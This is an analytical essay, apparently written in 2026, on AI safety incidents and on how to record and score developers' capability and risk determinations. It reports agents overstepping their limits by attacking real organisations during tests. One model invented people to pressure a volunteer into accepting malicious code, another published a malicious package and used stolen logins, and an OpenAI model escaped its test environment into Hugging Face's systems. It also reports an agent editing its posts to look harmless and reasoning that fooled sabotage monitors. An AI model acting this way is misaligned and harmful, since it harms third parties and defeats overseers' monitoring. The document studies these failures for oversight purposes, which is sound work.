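On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the unreleased model mentioned earlier had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of the institute's tests through a network that hides where traffic comes from.

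AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst of these, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's volunteers, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

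Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to others.

Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

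In its account, AISI lists its own mistakes and notes that GitHub, the site hosting the project, confirmed violations of its terms. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, which is hard to reconcile with these details.

Earlier assessments had described some of what Anthropic's models did. In the blog post *It was in the system card*, onyxdigital points to findings that AISI contributed to the system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July. AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack "small enterprise networks with weak security" once it had access to them, and that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were similarly capable. It was later found that Anthropic's models had entered real systems through weak passwords and unprotected pages, without using any complex flaw. onyxdigital argues that the measurements were right, but that nobody connected them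 to decisions about how to contain the models.

This description fits Anthropic's incidents well, although they had already happened when the system card came out. It fits AISI's worst incident less well, because attacking a weak network from the inside is a different skill from inventing people to deceive a volunteer. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. The system card also reported that Mythos 5 turned web browser crashes into full working attacks in 221 of 250 trials, though according to Anthropic, its models had not needed anything so advanced in its incidents.

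The incidents at Anthropic and AISI don't contradict earlier findings about the models' capabilities. Published results had described these models as strong attackers, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold for them to fall below. The assumptions that failed were about containment and conduct. Anthropic assumed that the exercises were sealed off from the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also didn't specifically instruct the agents to leave real people alone, since it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

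According to onyxdigital, an OpenAI model found a previously unknown flaw, escaped its test environment and spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had left the model unmonitored because of an informal guess about its capability, and the incident counts only against that guess. It doesn't contradict a published finding that OpenAI's released models were safe, because the company had treated them as possibly High for cyberattack since February. The incident suggests that a developer's working assumptions about a new model can lag behind its published findings on older ones.

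### Why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating

The incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated that risk as "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's summer 2025 models. Anthropic kept the rating at very low in February 2026 and raised it to low in August.

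Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents. The Next Web reports that the company thought its existing arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain of them. Senior staff disagreed about the decision, as shown in a review of the draft that Anthropic commissioned from Claude and then published.

Mowshowitz thinks the "very low" rating was never tenable and would be inclined to say "medium". One of his objections is that Anthropic rated one part of the total risk, the risk that someone deliberately builds a flaw into a model, as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He also notes that Anthropic does not define the ratings strictly, so the choice between them depends partly on impressions.

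Anthropic became less sure how its models would use the abilities it already knew about, but the new rating did not come with a new finding about what they can do. The company kept its claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic's argument depends mainly on this claim.

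In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In a fuller analysis after the Risk Report, Anthropic (2026) concluded that this description had been too generous. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, editing the evidence the model saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

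Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent of the time. All three models did so after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the percentages may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic admits that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. This weakens the support for the earlier "very low" risk rating, which relied partly on such tests. It does not show that the rating was wrong, because the rating concerned catastrophes and the incidents were far smaller.

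Some later evidence also bears on covert capabilities. Anthropic found that monitors designed to check its models' reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning made it look as if nothing real was at stake. The model may not have intended this. Anthropic writes that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents the company examined. That analysis did not cover AISI's test, in which the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone publicly challenged it.

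### Eleven months without biological filters

Another of Anthropic's ratings changed because the filters that block help with biological weapons were switched off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors lacked screening that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers described in Anthropic's lower threshold.

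The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off logging as well as blocking, so Anthropic had no record of suspicious requests to review. After discovering the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful uses.

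This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous conversations. Nobody knows how many it missed unless staff also read a sample of the conversations it did not flag.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. According to ai.rud.is, this assessment was for the category covering known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now writes that the original report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

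The company did not have to change its view of the models' abilities to make this correction. Suppose that filters miss a share *m* of dangerous requests, and that a share *f* of those requests arrives by a route with no filter. The share that the model answers is then

*f* + (1 − *f*)*m*.

If filters cover every request but miss 2 per cent of the dangerous ones, the model answers 2 per cent of dangerous requests. If 5 per cent of dangerous requests bypass the filters, the same model answers 6.9 per cent, more than three times as many. An attacker who knew about the gap would have used it every time. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

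Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the discovery worried Anthropic because it made other unknown gaps of the same kind more likely. A second gap had already appeared in April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks.

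### What missing reports prove

Developers sometimes point out that nobody has reported serious misuse of a model, or that they have seen no sign of a given kind of misbehaviour. How much this proves depends on how likely a report would be if the thing had happened. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the reports, that serious misuse occurred, and *d* the probability that it would have led to a published report. If there is no report, the probability that misuse occurred falls to

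*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

If the probability of misuse is initially 20 per cent, and misuse would have a 90 per cent chance of being publicly reported, then an absence of reports lowers that probability to 2.4 per cent and is good evidence that no misuse occurred. But misuse is reported only if it happens where someone is monitoring, the monitor recognises it, and the company publishes it. If the chances of those steps are 50, 60 and 50 per cent, the chance of a public report is only 15 per cent, and an absence of reports lowers the probability of misuse only from 20 to 17.5 per cent.

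A lack of reported incidents is even weaker evidence about capability, because a dangerous ability causes no incident until someone tries to use it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can help a novice make a weapon. If it can, there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone makes a serious attempt within a year, and a 50 per cent chance that the public would hear of it. After a year with no publicly known attempt, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50 to 49.4 per cent. Mowshowitz expects that few people will want to attempt such an attack, and that the first will probably come well after models have made it possible.

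The events of 2026 suggest that *d* was often low. On the contractor platforms, it was close to zero for eleven months because logging was off. A developer also cannot monitor users who reach its models through resellers that do not log content, or who move to a competitor when a filter blocks them.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of its models is also partial. It covers the most common programming tools heavily, but Mowshowitz reports that it samples only about 0.2 per cent of some other traffic. If a model misbehaved there 100 times, the chance of sampling at least one instance would be about 18 per cent, rising to about 86 per cent if it misbehaved 1,000 times. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably have to make many attempts, and that monitors would catch at least one. This argument is reasonable for behaviour that recurs often, but such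 sparse sampling offers little protection against an action that needs to succeed only once.

Developers often discovered incidents late, even when they had records of them. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest of the incidents disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. He also noted that an OpenAI team had observed its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had escalated it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

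The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Such a search is much better evidence than an absence of complaints. It also found all four known incidents again, a modest test of its reliability. A search that detected only 47 per cent of such incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so this result can't rule out that the search misses about half.

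Companies also choose what to publish, except for cases the law requires them to report. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found, so they don't show how common misuse is. Its sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions is more useful for that. The sweep found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Casar complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. The August Risk Report also redacted an incident that Claude, in its review, considered among the most informative about the models' alignment.

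The absence of misuse reports is more informative about some dangers than others. Criminals attack computer systems every day and their victims often notice, so a year without a reported AI-run attack of a particular kind would be fairly good evidence that ordinary criminals could not use the released models to carry one out. A year without reports would be weaker evidence about biological weapons, because very few people try to make them and someone who was slowly succeeding would not have any victims yet.

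## How a record of determinations could be kept

Anyone who checks an old determination must first find out what the developer said, about which model, and on what grounds. This information is usually scattered across a system card, a policy that may have changed since, and remarks to journalists. A record started on the day of the determination would save this work. It would also stop both developers and critics from adjusting the claim after the evidence came in.

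### What each entry needs

An entry has to name the exact version of the model it covers and the version that each piece of evidence came from. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of staff who had used Claude Opus 4.6, but some of that use involved checkpoints earlier than the final one. The report's biology section uses results from a trial with Claude Opus 4 as evidence about Opus 4.6, because the company had not repeated the trial. Anthropic disclosed both facts. If an entry left them out, a later reader would think the company had tested the released model more thoroughly than it had.

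The entry should include the full text of the threshold, because a link may later lead to different wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer had those thresholds. Someone who read only the final version would not know that they had existed. Anthropic makes earlier wording easier to check by keeping old versions of its policy online, several of them with the changes marked.

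Dates and verdicts are also easy to record wrongly. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes its models as of 15 July, so evidence from early August doesn't show that the description was wrong. The February report calls the risk from automated research "low" in one passage and "very low" in its conclusion. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body, so an entry copied from the earlier summary would have the wrong rating. An entry should therefore quote the verdict, identify the version of the document, and keep the capability finding separate from the risk rating.

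Developers rarely state their confidence as a number. A forum thread started by andsoitis quotes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic placed the model below its threshold for automated research "with less confidence than for any prior model". A reader can't tell from this whether the company was 95 per cent sure or 60. The staff survey on Opus 4.6 had a similar problem. According to METR, the most reassuring answer employees could give to the main question was that the model had less than a 50 per cent chance of becoming a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49 per cent.

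To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities: the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts, whether the model could refuse, and how they graded the answers. Even careful developers get these details wrong. In the same June corrections, Anthropic admitted that it had described a change to the grading of one benchmark but had run the tests before making that change.

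The entry should also list the evidence and identify which parts decided the outcome. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one of Anthropic's internal research tests, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's other tests had also become too easy, so the company relied mainly on the staff survey, which had 16 respondents. Five of them initially gave answers less reassuring than the lowest option, and the company contacted them to clarify. An entry that listed only "internal evaluations and a staff survey" would not show that the survey had outweighed a test that could no longer rule the capability out.

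### Writing a resolution rule

The remaining fields are the resolution rule, the dates on which someone will apply it, and the person or body that decides the outcome.

Suppose that when OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold for biology in April 2025, it had added a rule. By the end of June 2026, a named panel would take the largest randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work with o3 or similar models. It would compare the success rates with and without AI, and take the 95 per cent interval for their ratio, from *L* to *U*. If OpenAI had defined meaningful help as multiplying a novice's chance of success by at least *m*, the panel would decide as follows:

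- if *U* < *m*, the determination was right;
- if *L* ≥ *m*, the models had the capability;
- otherwise, the determination is unresolved.

In Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial, the interval for completing all the core tasks was 0.24 to 2.62. The panel would find that OpenAI was right if *m* were 3 but would have to call the determination unresolved if *m* were 2, so someone who could choose *m* after reading the results could also choose the verdict.

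If the models did have the capability, the panel would need to ask whether a novice could have used the same methods in April 2025. If so, the determination was wrong when it was made; if not, it became outdated later.

The rule must also cover cases where no suitable evidence appears. If a lack of evidence counts as confirmation, a developer benefits whenever nobody tests its model. It is better to leave the entry unresolved and set another date.

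Fixed review dates prevent a different bias, since people who reopen entries only after an incident or a surprising test result will find many mistakes and hardly any confirmations. Twelve months would be a reasonable first interval for biology, since the results of the 2025 trial came out ten months after o3. A cyber determination needs an earlier review because larger budgets and better tools arrive faster. Events such as a new scaffold, a successor that crosses the threshold, or the developer's decision to retire the model should also prompt a review.

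Naming the person who decides matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. METR, Anthropic and outside commentators have discussed how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research, and nobody has the job of declaring the question settled.

### Three sample entries

The table applies these fields to three determinations. Details for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's February report. Details for the August determination come from the policy then in force, Mowshowitz's analysis and a news story on Webull.

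| Field | o3, biology | Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | Anthropic's July 2026 models, automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release version and one that does not refuse | Opus 4.6, with some survey evidence from earlier checkpoints | Models as of 15 July, including the unreleased Model 1 and Model 2 |
| Threshold | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress, plausibly through automation |
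| Date | April 2025 | February 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Verdict | Below High | Threshold not met; risk very low | Threshold not met; risk low |
| Confidence | **No number**; "on the cusp" of High | **No number** | **No number**; lower than before |
| Elicitation | No refusals; web browsing in some tests | Staff's ordinary use; **settings of internal tests not public** | **Settings of internal tests not public** |
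| Evidence | Four written tests | Software and research tests, 16-person survey, pace of progress | Pace of progress, research tests, staff use; partly redacted |
| Resolution rule | **Blank** | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Review date | **Blank** | **Blank**, though another Risk Report was due within six months | **Blank**, though another Risk Report is due within six months |
| Who decides the outcome | **Blank** | **Blank** | **Blank** |
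| Status in December 2026 | Right but poorly supported if "meaningful" means tripling success; unresolved if it means doubling | Right but poorly supported | Unresolved on the pace of progress |

The developers did say who approves their determinations, but it would be awkward for the same people to decide a year later whether those determinations were right.

The third entry shows why the exact threshold matters. News stories described Anthropic's test as whether research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That description would include a case where progress stayed at its old pace only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere, but Anthropic had revised its policy in July to exclude that case, however much AI was contributing. The policy compares the current pace both with the pace the company would expect and with the fastest it had sustained, without much help from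 AI, over at least three generations of models. It doesn't specify which three, so a usable resolution rule would name them, choose the index of capability, and specify who could see the unredacted scores.

### Existing reports, reviews and databases

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing to a periodic review. Each one must cover every publicly deployed model, so older models are covered again, although the company may analyse similar ones as a group. Anthropic's policy also requires it to look back at changes in its safeguards, decisions to use new models internally, and missed goals. The policy does not require it to say whether the last report's findings about capability have held up. In August the company raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that it had left filters off for contractors, but that mistake concerned safeguards, which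 the policy requires it to revisit.

Other developers promise less. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Several of the criteria concern what a record of determinations would need.

| What the framework promises | Highest scores | Weak scores |
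|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches what real attackers could do | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Testing at set intervals | Anthropic 100%; Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Allowing for improvements made after training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Monitoring whether safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI 43% | Six at 10% or below |
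| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | None | All twelve at 0% |

Microsoft's promise to re-evaluate models at least every six months is particularly useful for a record, because the company will check how fine-tuning and new tools have changed what the models can do. However, Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, not what they did. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, so the top score for testing at set intervals is for a schedule that no longer applies.

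Outside reviews come closer to judging an old determination. In its review of the February report, METR gave each of Anthropic's main claims separate grades for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed. A record could use the same format, since a single grade would not distinguish a correct claim from a well-supported one.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model the company has judged to be over its threshold for automated research. For models it judges to be below that threshold, the company has to arrange a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, which the Trust did not do for the August report. Anthropic has invited METR to review below-threshold determinations anyway, but a record that relied on compulsory reviews could miss the ones that most need checking.

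Collections of system cards preserve what developers said at release. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, which came to about 476,000 words with supporting pages. They found that companies often run different tests, or run the same benchmark with different tools and settings. The resulting website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, condenses the evidence on 28 models, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, into a format like trading cards. This makes the models easier to compare, but a card about a model's release doesn't show whether the developer's safety finding was later overturned.

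Incident databases are organised around harm. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* classes the news about Model 2 as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred. It also states that Anthropic was withholding the model because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity, but Mowshowitz, who read the full report, thought several reasons were plausible, including that the company had built the model for specialised internal work. Developers' own misuse reports are more reliable about which model was involved, but they do not always give the exact version, which is needed to link a misuse case to a determination. Anthropic (2026) states in its September report that the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and names the exact version in only some of them.

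### What the law requires

None of the three main laws and codes requires a developer to say whether an old determination was right, though the European Union's comes closest. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. They must update that report if they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. Better testing methods, new tools and serious incidents can be grounds. For a company's most capable models on the market, the code also calls for an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

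If a new scaffold made an old model much better at cyberattacks, a signatory would have to reassess the model. It would have to correct its current assessment, but not say whether the first one was wrong when made or became outdated later. The full reports go to the AI Office, not to the public.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. They do not have to publish a new assessment when an unmodified model becomes more capable because its users have found better methods. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework,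 though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act might have gone further on record-keeping. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to repeat them. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill that December brought the law closer to California's. Like California's, it concentrates on frameworks and incidents and does not require a review of old determinations. These omissions are unsurprising, since GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for all three regimes, and those frameworks did not require such a review either.

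### Who should keep it

Developers have the best access to the model, the logs and the staff who ran the tests, so they can fill in most of an entry on the day of release with little effort. But they also have the strongest reasons to write vague resolution rules and to leave unflattering entries unresolved.

Independent evaluators have less to lose from finding a mistake, but they need the developer's permission to investigate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that the companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose, but had no editorial control. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitoring, according to METR (2026). METR had weaker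 terms for its review of the February Risk Report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. Evaluators that hope to be invited back also have some reason to be lenient, even if nobody edits their text.

A public body could have legal powers to demand information, and could keep the record going if a company or nonprofit closed. Without such powers, even a public official may not get full answers. Congressman Casar asked Anthropic which models, dates and types of evaluation its search of 141,006 test runs had covered, and complained that the company did not fully answer. But a government that promotes its national AI industry may not want to announce that a leading company was wrong, and a government institute that tested a model before release would be judging its own work.

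The best arrangement would probably divide the work among three parties. The developer would file the entry, including the resolution rule, before release. A public body would hold the complete copy and publish the harmless fields with a date stamp. An evaluator that took no part in the original decision would determine the outcome, and a common fund would pay it so that it didn't depend on the company it was judging. This would be slower than letting developers judge their own findings, and giving the evaluator access would require a law or an industry agreement.

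### Objections to keeping a record

Publishing mistakes could make developers less candid. A company that expects critics to quote its errors may stop giving reasons, or use wording too vague to contradict. This is a serious problem because most retrospective checks depend on candid documents. Anthropic's private admission that it might have passed its threshold was more informative than its public statement, and fear of having mistakes published could discourage even private admissions.

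A record can reduce the penalty for candour by noting who found each mistake and crediting developers that report their own. It should also show blank fields next to the developer's name, so that vagueness also counts against the developer. There is some evidence that disclosure can improve a company's reputation. The August Risk Report revealed several failures, and Mowshowitz criticised much of its reasoning, but he ended up with a moderately better view of Anthropic because it had revealed so much. This is only one reader's reaction, and Anthropic chose what to disclose. SB 53 offers a little more protection. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest determination that turns out to be wrong should not be an offence.

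Some details, such as a scoring guide for weapons questions, could help an attacker. Others could help a competitor, and Anthropic considers details of its research pace commercially sensitive. But the model's name, the threshold, the date, the verdict, the confidence and the name of the judge are rarely dangerous to publish. The developer could seal the rest in a file and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the contents. The evaluator could later open the file and use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the rule. Anthropic's policy already requires it to disclose that each redaction exists and to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees.

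If a sealed resolution rule concerns the developer's rate of progress, even the outcome reveals something about that rate, and the public would have to trust the evaluator's reading of confidential evidence. A sealed rule is still much better than none, because the developer can't change it.

The model may also be unavailable by the time better tests exist, because developers withdraw old models to free computing power for new ones. A withdrawn model poses little danger to the public, but the determination about it is still useful as evidence of how good the developer's judgment was. Open-weight models rarely have this problem, since anyone with a copy can test them years later.

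For other models, the developer has to keep the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserving weights costs little compared with keeping a model in service, but it doesn't give outsiders access, and old weights may need old software to run. The rules for the record could therefore require a final round of tests shortly before retirement, using the best methods then available, and give the evaluator a right to request later runs on the developer's servers.

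If even that is impossible, the evaluator can go back to saved transcripts to correct a grading error or discover that a tool was broken, as METR did when it corrected its time horizons without rerunning any model. Transcripts can't show what the model would have done with a tool it was never given. An entry that depends on that question should stay in the record as unresolved, with the reason stated, because deleting it would make the developer's history look more complete than it is.

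## How a record could be used to score and calibrate evaluators

Once enough entries in a record are settled, anyone can count how many of an evaluator's below-threshold determinations were wrong. Judging whether the evaluator was overconfident also requires knowing how sure they said they were. An evaluator is calibrated if their stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 5 per cent of the determinations they give a 5 per cent chance of being wrong turn out wrong.

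A call of "below threshold" can't be scored for calibration unless the evaluator attaches a probability to it. Suppose 3 of 20 such calls are wrong. An evaluator who meant "almost certainly below" was overconfident, while one who meant "probably below" was, if anything, too cautious. The answers to the staff survey that METR criticised were similarly vague. The evaluator also has to say what the probability covers. The chance that a call is wrong when made is different from the chance that better tools will make it out of date within two years, so each needs its own number. The examples below use only the first.

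### Three mistakes in twenty calls

Take an invented evaluator who makes 20 below-threshold calls and gives each a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Later evidence overturns three of them. The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities is, averages the squared gap between each probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *N* is the number of calls, *fᵢ* is the stated chance that call *i* is wrong, and *oᵢ* is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

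Each of the 17 correct calls contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, and each of the three mistakes contributes 0.95² = 0.9025. The total is 2.75, so the score is 2.75 ÷ 20 = 0.1375. If the evaluator had said 15 per cent every time, the score would have been 0.1275.

The difference is small because the evaluator gave every model the same number. When someone states the same probability *f* for every call and a share *r* turn out wrong, the score is

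*r*(1 − *r*) + (*f* − *r*)².

Here that is 0.1275 + 0.01. Only the 0.01 comes from poor calibration. The other 0.1275 comes from not knowing which three models were the problem, and an evaluator can reduce it only by telling those models apart from the rest. An evaluator who had given the findings on those three a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, and the other findings 5 per cent, would have scored about 0.026.

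Three mistakes in 20 calls don't prove overconfidence either. If the calls were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, three or more would still turn out wrong about 7.5 per cent of the time. But exactly three mistakes are about four times as likely from an evaluator whose true error rate is 15 per cent as from one whose rate is 5 per cent, so a reader should adjust the evaluator's next "5 per cent" upward. A simple way is to treat the evaluator's own figure as a record of one mistake in 20 earlier calls. Adding the new results gives 4 mistakes in 40, or 10 per cent.

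An error-free record is also weak evidence of a low error rate unless it is long. An evaluator with no errors in 20 independent calls could still have a true error rate as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The evaluator would need 59 calls without an error to bring that upper limit below 5 per cent. Distinguishing an error rate of 15 per cent from one of 5 per cent with reasonable reliability takes about 50 calls, or more than twelve years for an evaluator who makes four a year.

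Other fields have far more data. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas. Even a forecasting contest may not show which of two good teams is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a lead that chance could easily explain (P = 0.935). A ranking of AI evaluators based on 20 judgments each would mostly reflect luck.

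### When only some calls get a re-test

Suppose only 8 of the 20 calls get a re-test, and the re-tests find the same three mistakes. If the other 12 calls were all right, the true error rate is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent. If all 12 were wrong, it is 15 in 20, or 75 per cent. The Brier score could be anywhere from 0.1375 to about 0.68.

The rate among the re-tested calls, 3 in 8, isn't a reliable estimate for the calls that weren't re-tested. Outside researchers tend to choose models they already suspect, which would make the figure too high. But it could be too low if developers give access mainly to the models they are most confident about.

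Random selection removes this bias. If the eight calls had been chosen at random, 37.5 per cent would be a fair but imprecise estimate for all 20, with a 95 per cent interval from 15 to 65 per cent. Random selection helps more when there are more calls. If 80 calls out of 200 were chosen at random for re-testing and the same share were mistaken, the interval would narrow to about 29 to 46 per cent. With 80 hand-picked re-tests and the same results, the true rate could still be anywhere from 15 to 75 per cent.

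Evaluators can do this and still follow up their suspicions. For example, they could re-test the four most doubtful calls and four of the other 16, chosen at random. If two of the doubtful calls and one of the random ones turned out wrong, the random mistake would count as four, because each call drawn represents four of the 16. The estimate would then be six mistakes in 20, or 30 per cent. The draw has to happen after the evaluators have filed their calls, or they might take more care with the ones they know will be checked.

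Random selection can't correct for weak re-tests. If a re-test detects only 60 per cent of mistakes, finding three among 20 calls suggests that there were about five. In biology, where trials with people are slow and expensive, a few models might have to be chosen by lottery for one large trial.

### Unfinished entries and shared mistakes

Some calls will have no outcome yet when someone calculates the score, and counting them as correct understates the evaluator's error rate. Suppose that ten of the 20 calls are two years old, the other ten are from the past six months, and all three mistakes are among the older ones. The overall error rate is 15 per cent, but the rate for the older calls is 30 per cent, which is a better guide to what the rate for the newer calls will be in two years.

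Leaving out unresolved calls can cause the opposite bias. Refuting a call is usually quicker than confirming one, so the first calls to be resolved may be mostly mistakes. The remedy is to score all calls of the same age together on a fixed date, and to publish how many remain unresolved, along with the best and worst scores possible depending on how those calls turn out.

That number may be large. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had known outcomes three years later. Wording can also keep a question open after a very similar event has happened. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed,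 the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

Errors in calls about successive models also tend to occur together, because the calls share methods, staff and sometimes a single full assessment. Suppose the 20 calls cover five families of four models, and the calls in each family are either all right or all wrong. If each family has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of three or more mistakes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for independent calls. If there are no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is 45 per cent rather than 14, because the 20 calls amount to only five independent tests.

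Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If the calls in each family of *m* models have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* calls contain about as much information as

*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of one half, the 20 calls are worth about eight. Calls by different developers can be linked too, since a better public scaffold might overturn several companies' cyber findings in the same week. A record should therefore note which calls rest on the same assessment or method, so that readers can count mistakes by family as well as by model.

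### Misses cost more than false alarms

A miss is a finding that a model is below the threshold when it is actually above it. The Brier score penalizes too much confidence and too little equally. If the true error rate is 15 per cent, an estimate of either 5 or 25 per cent adds 0.01 to the score, but the two mistakes may have very different consequences for the public.

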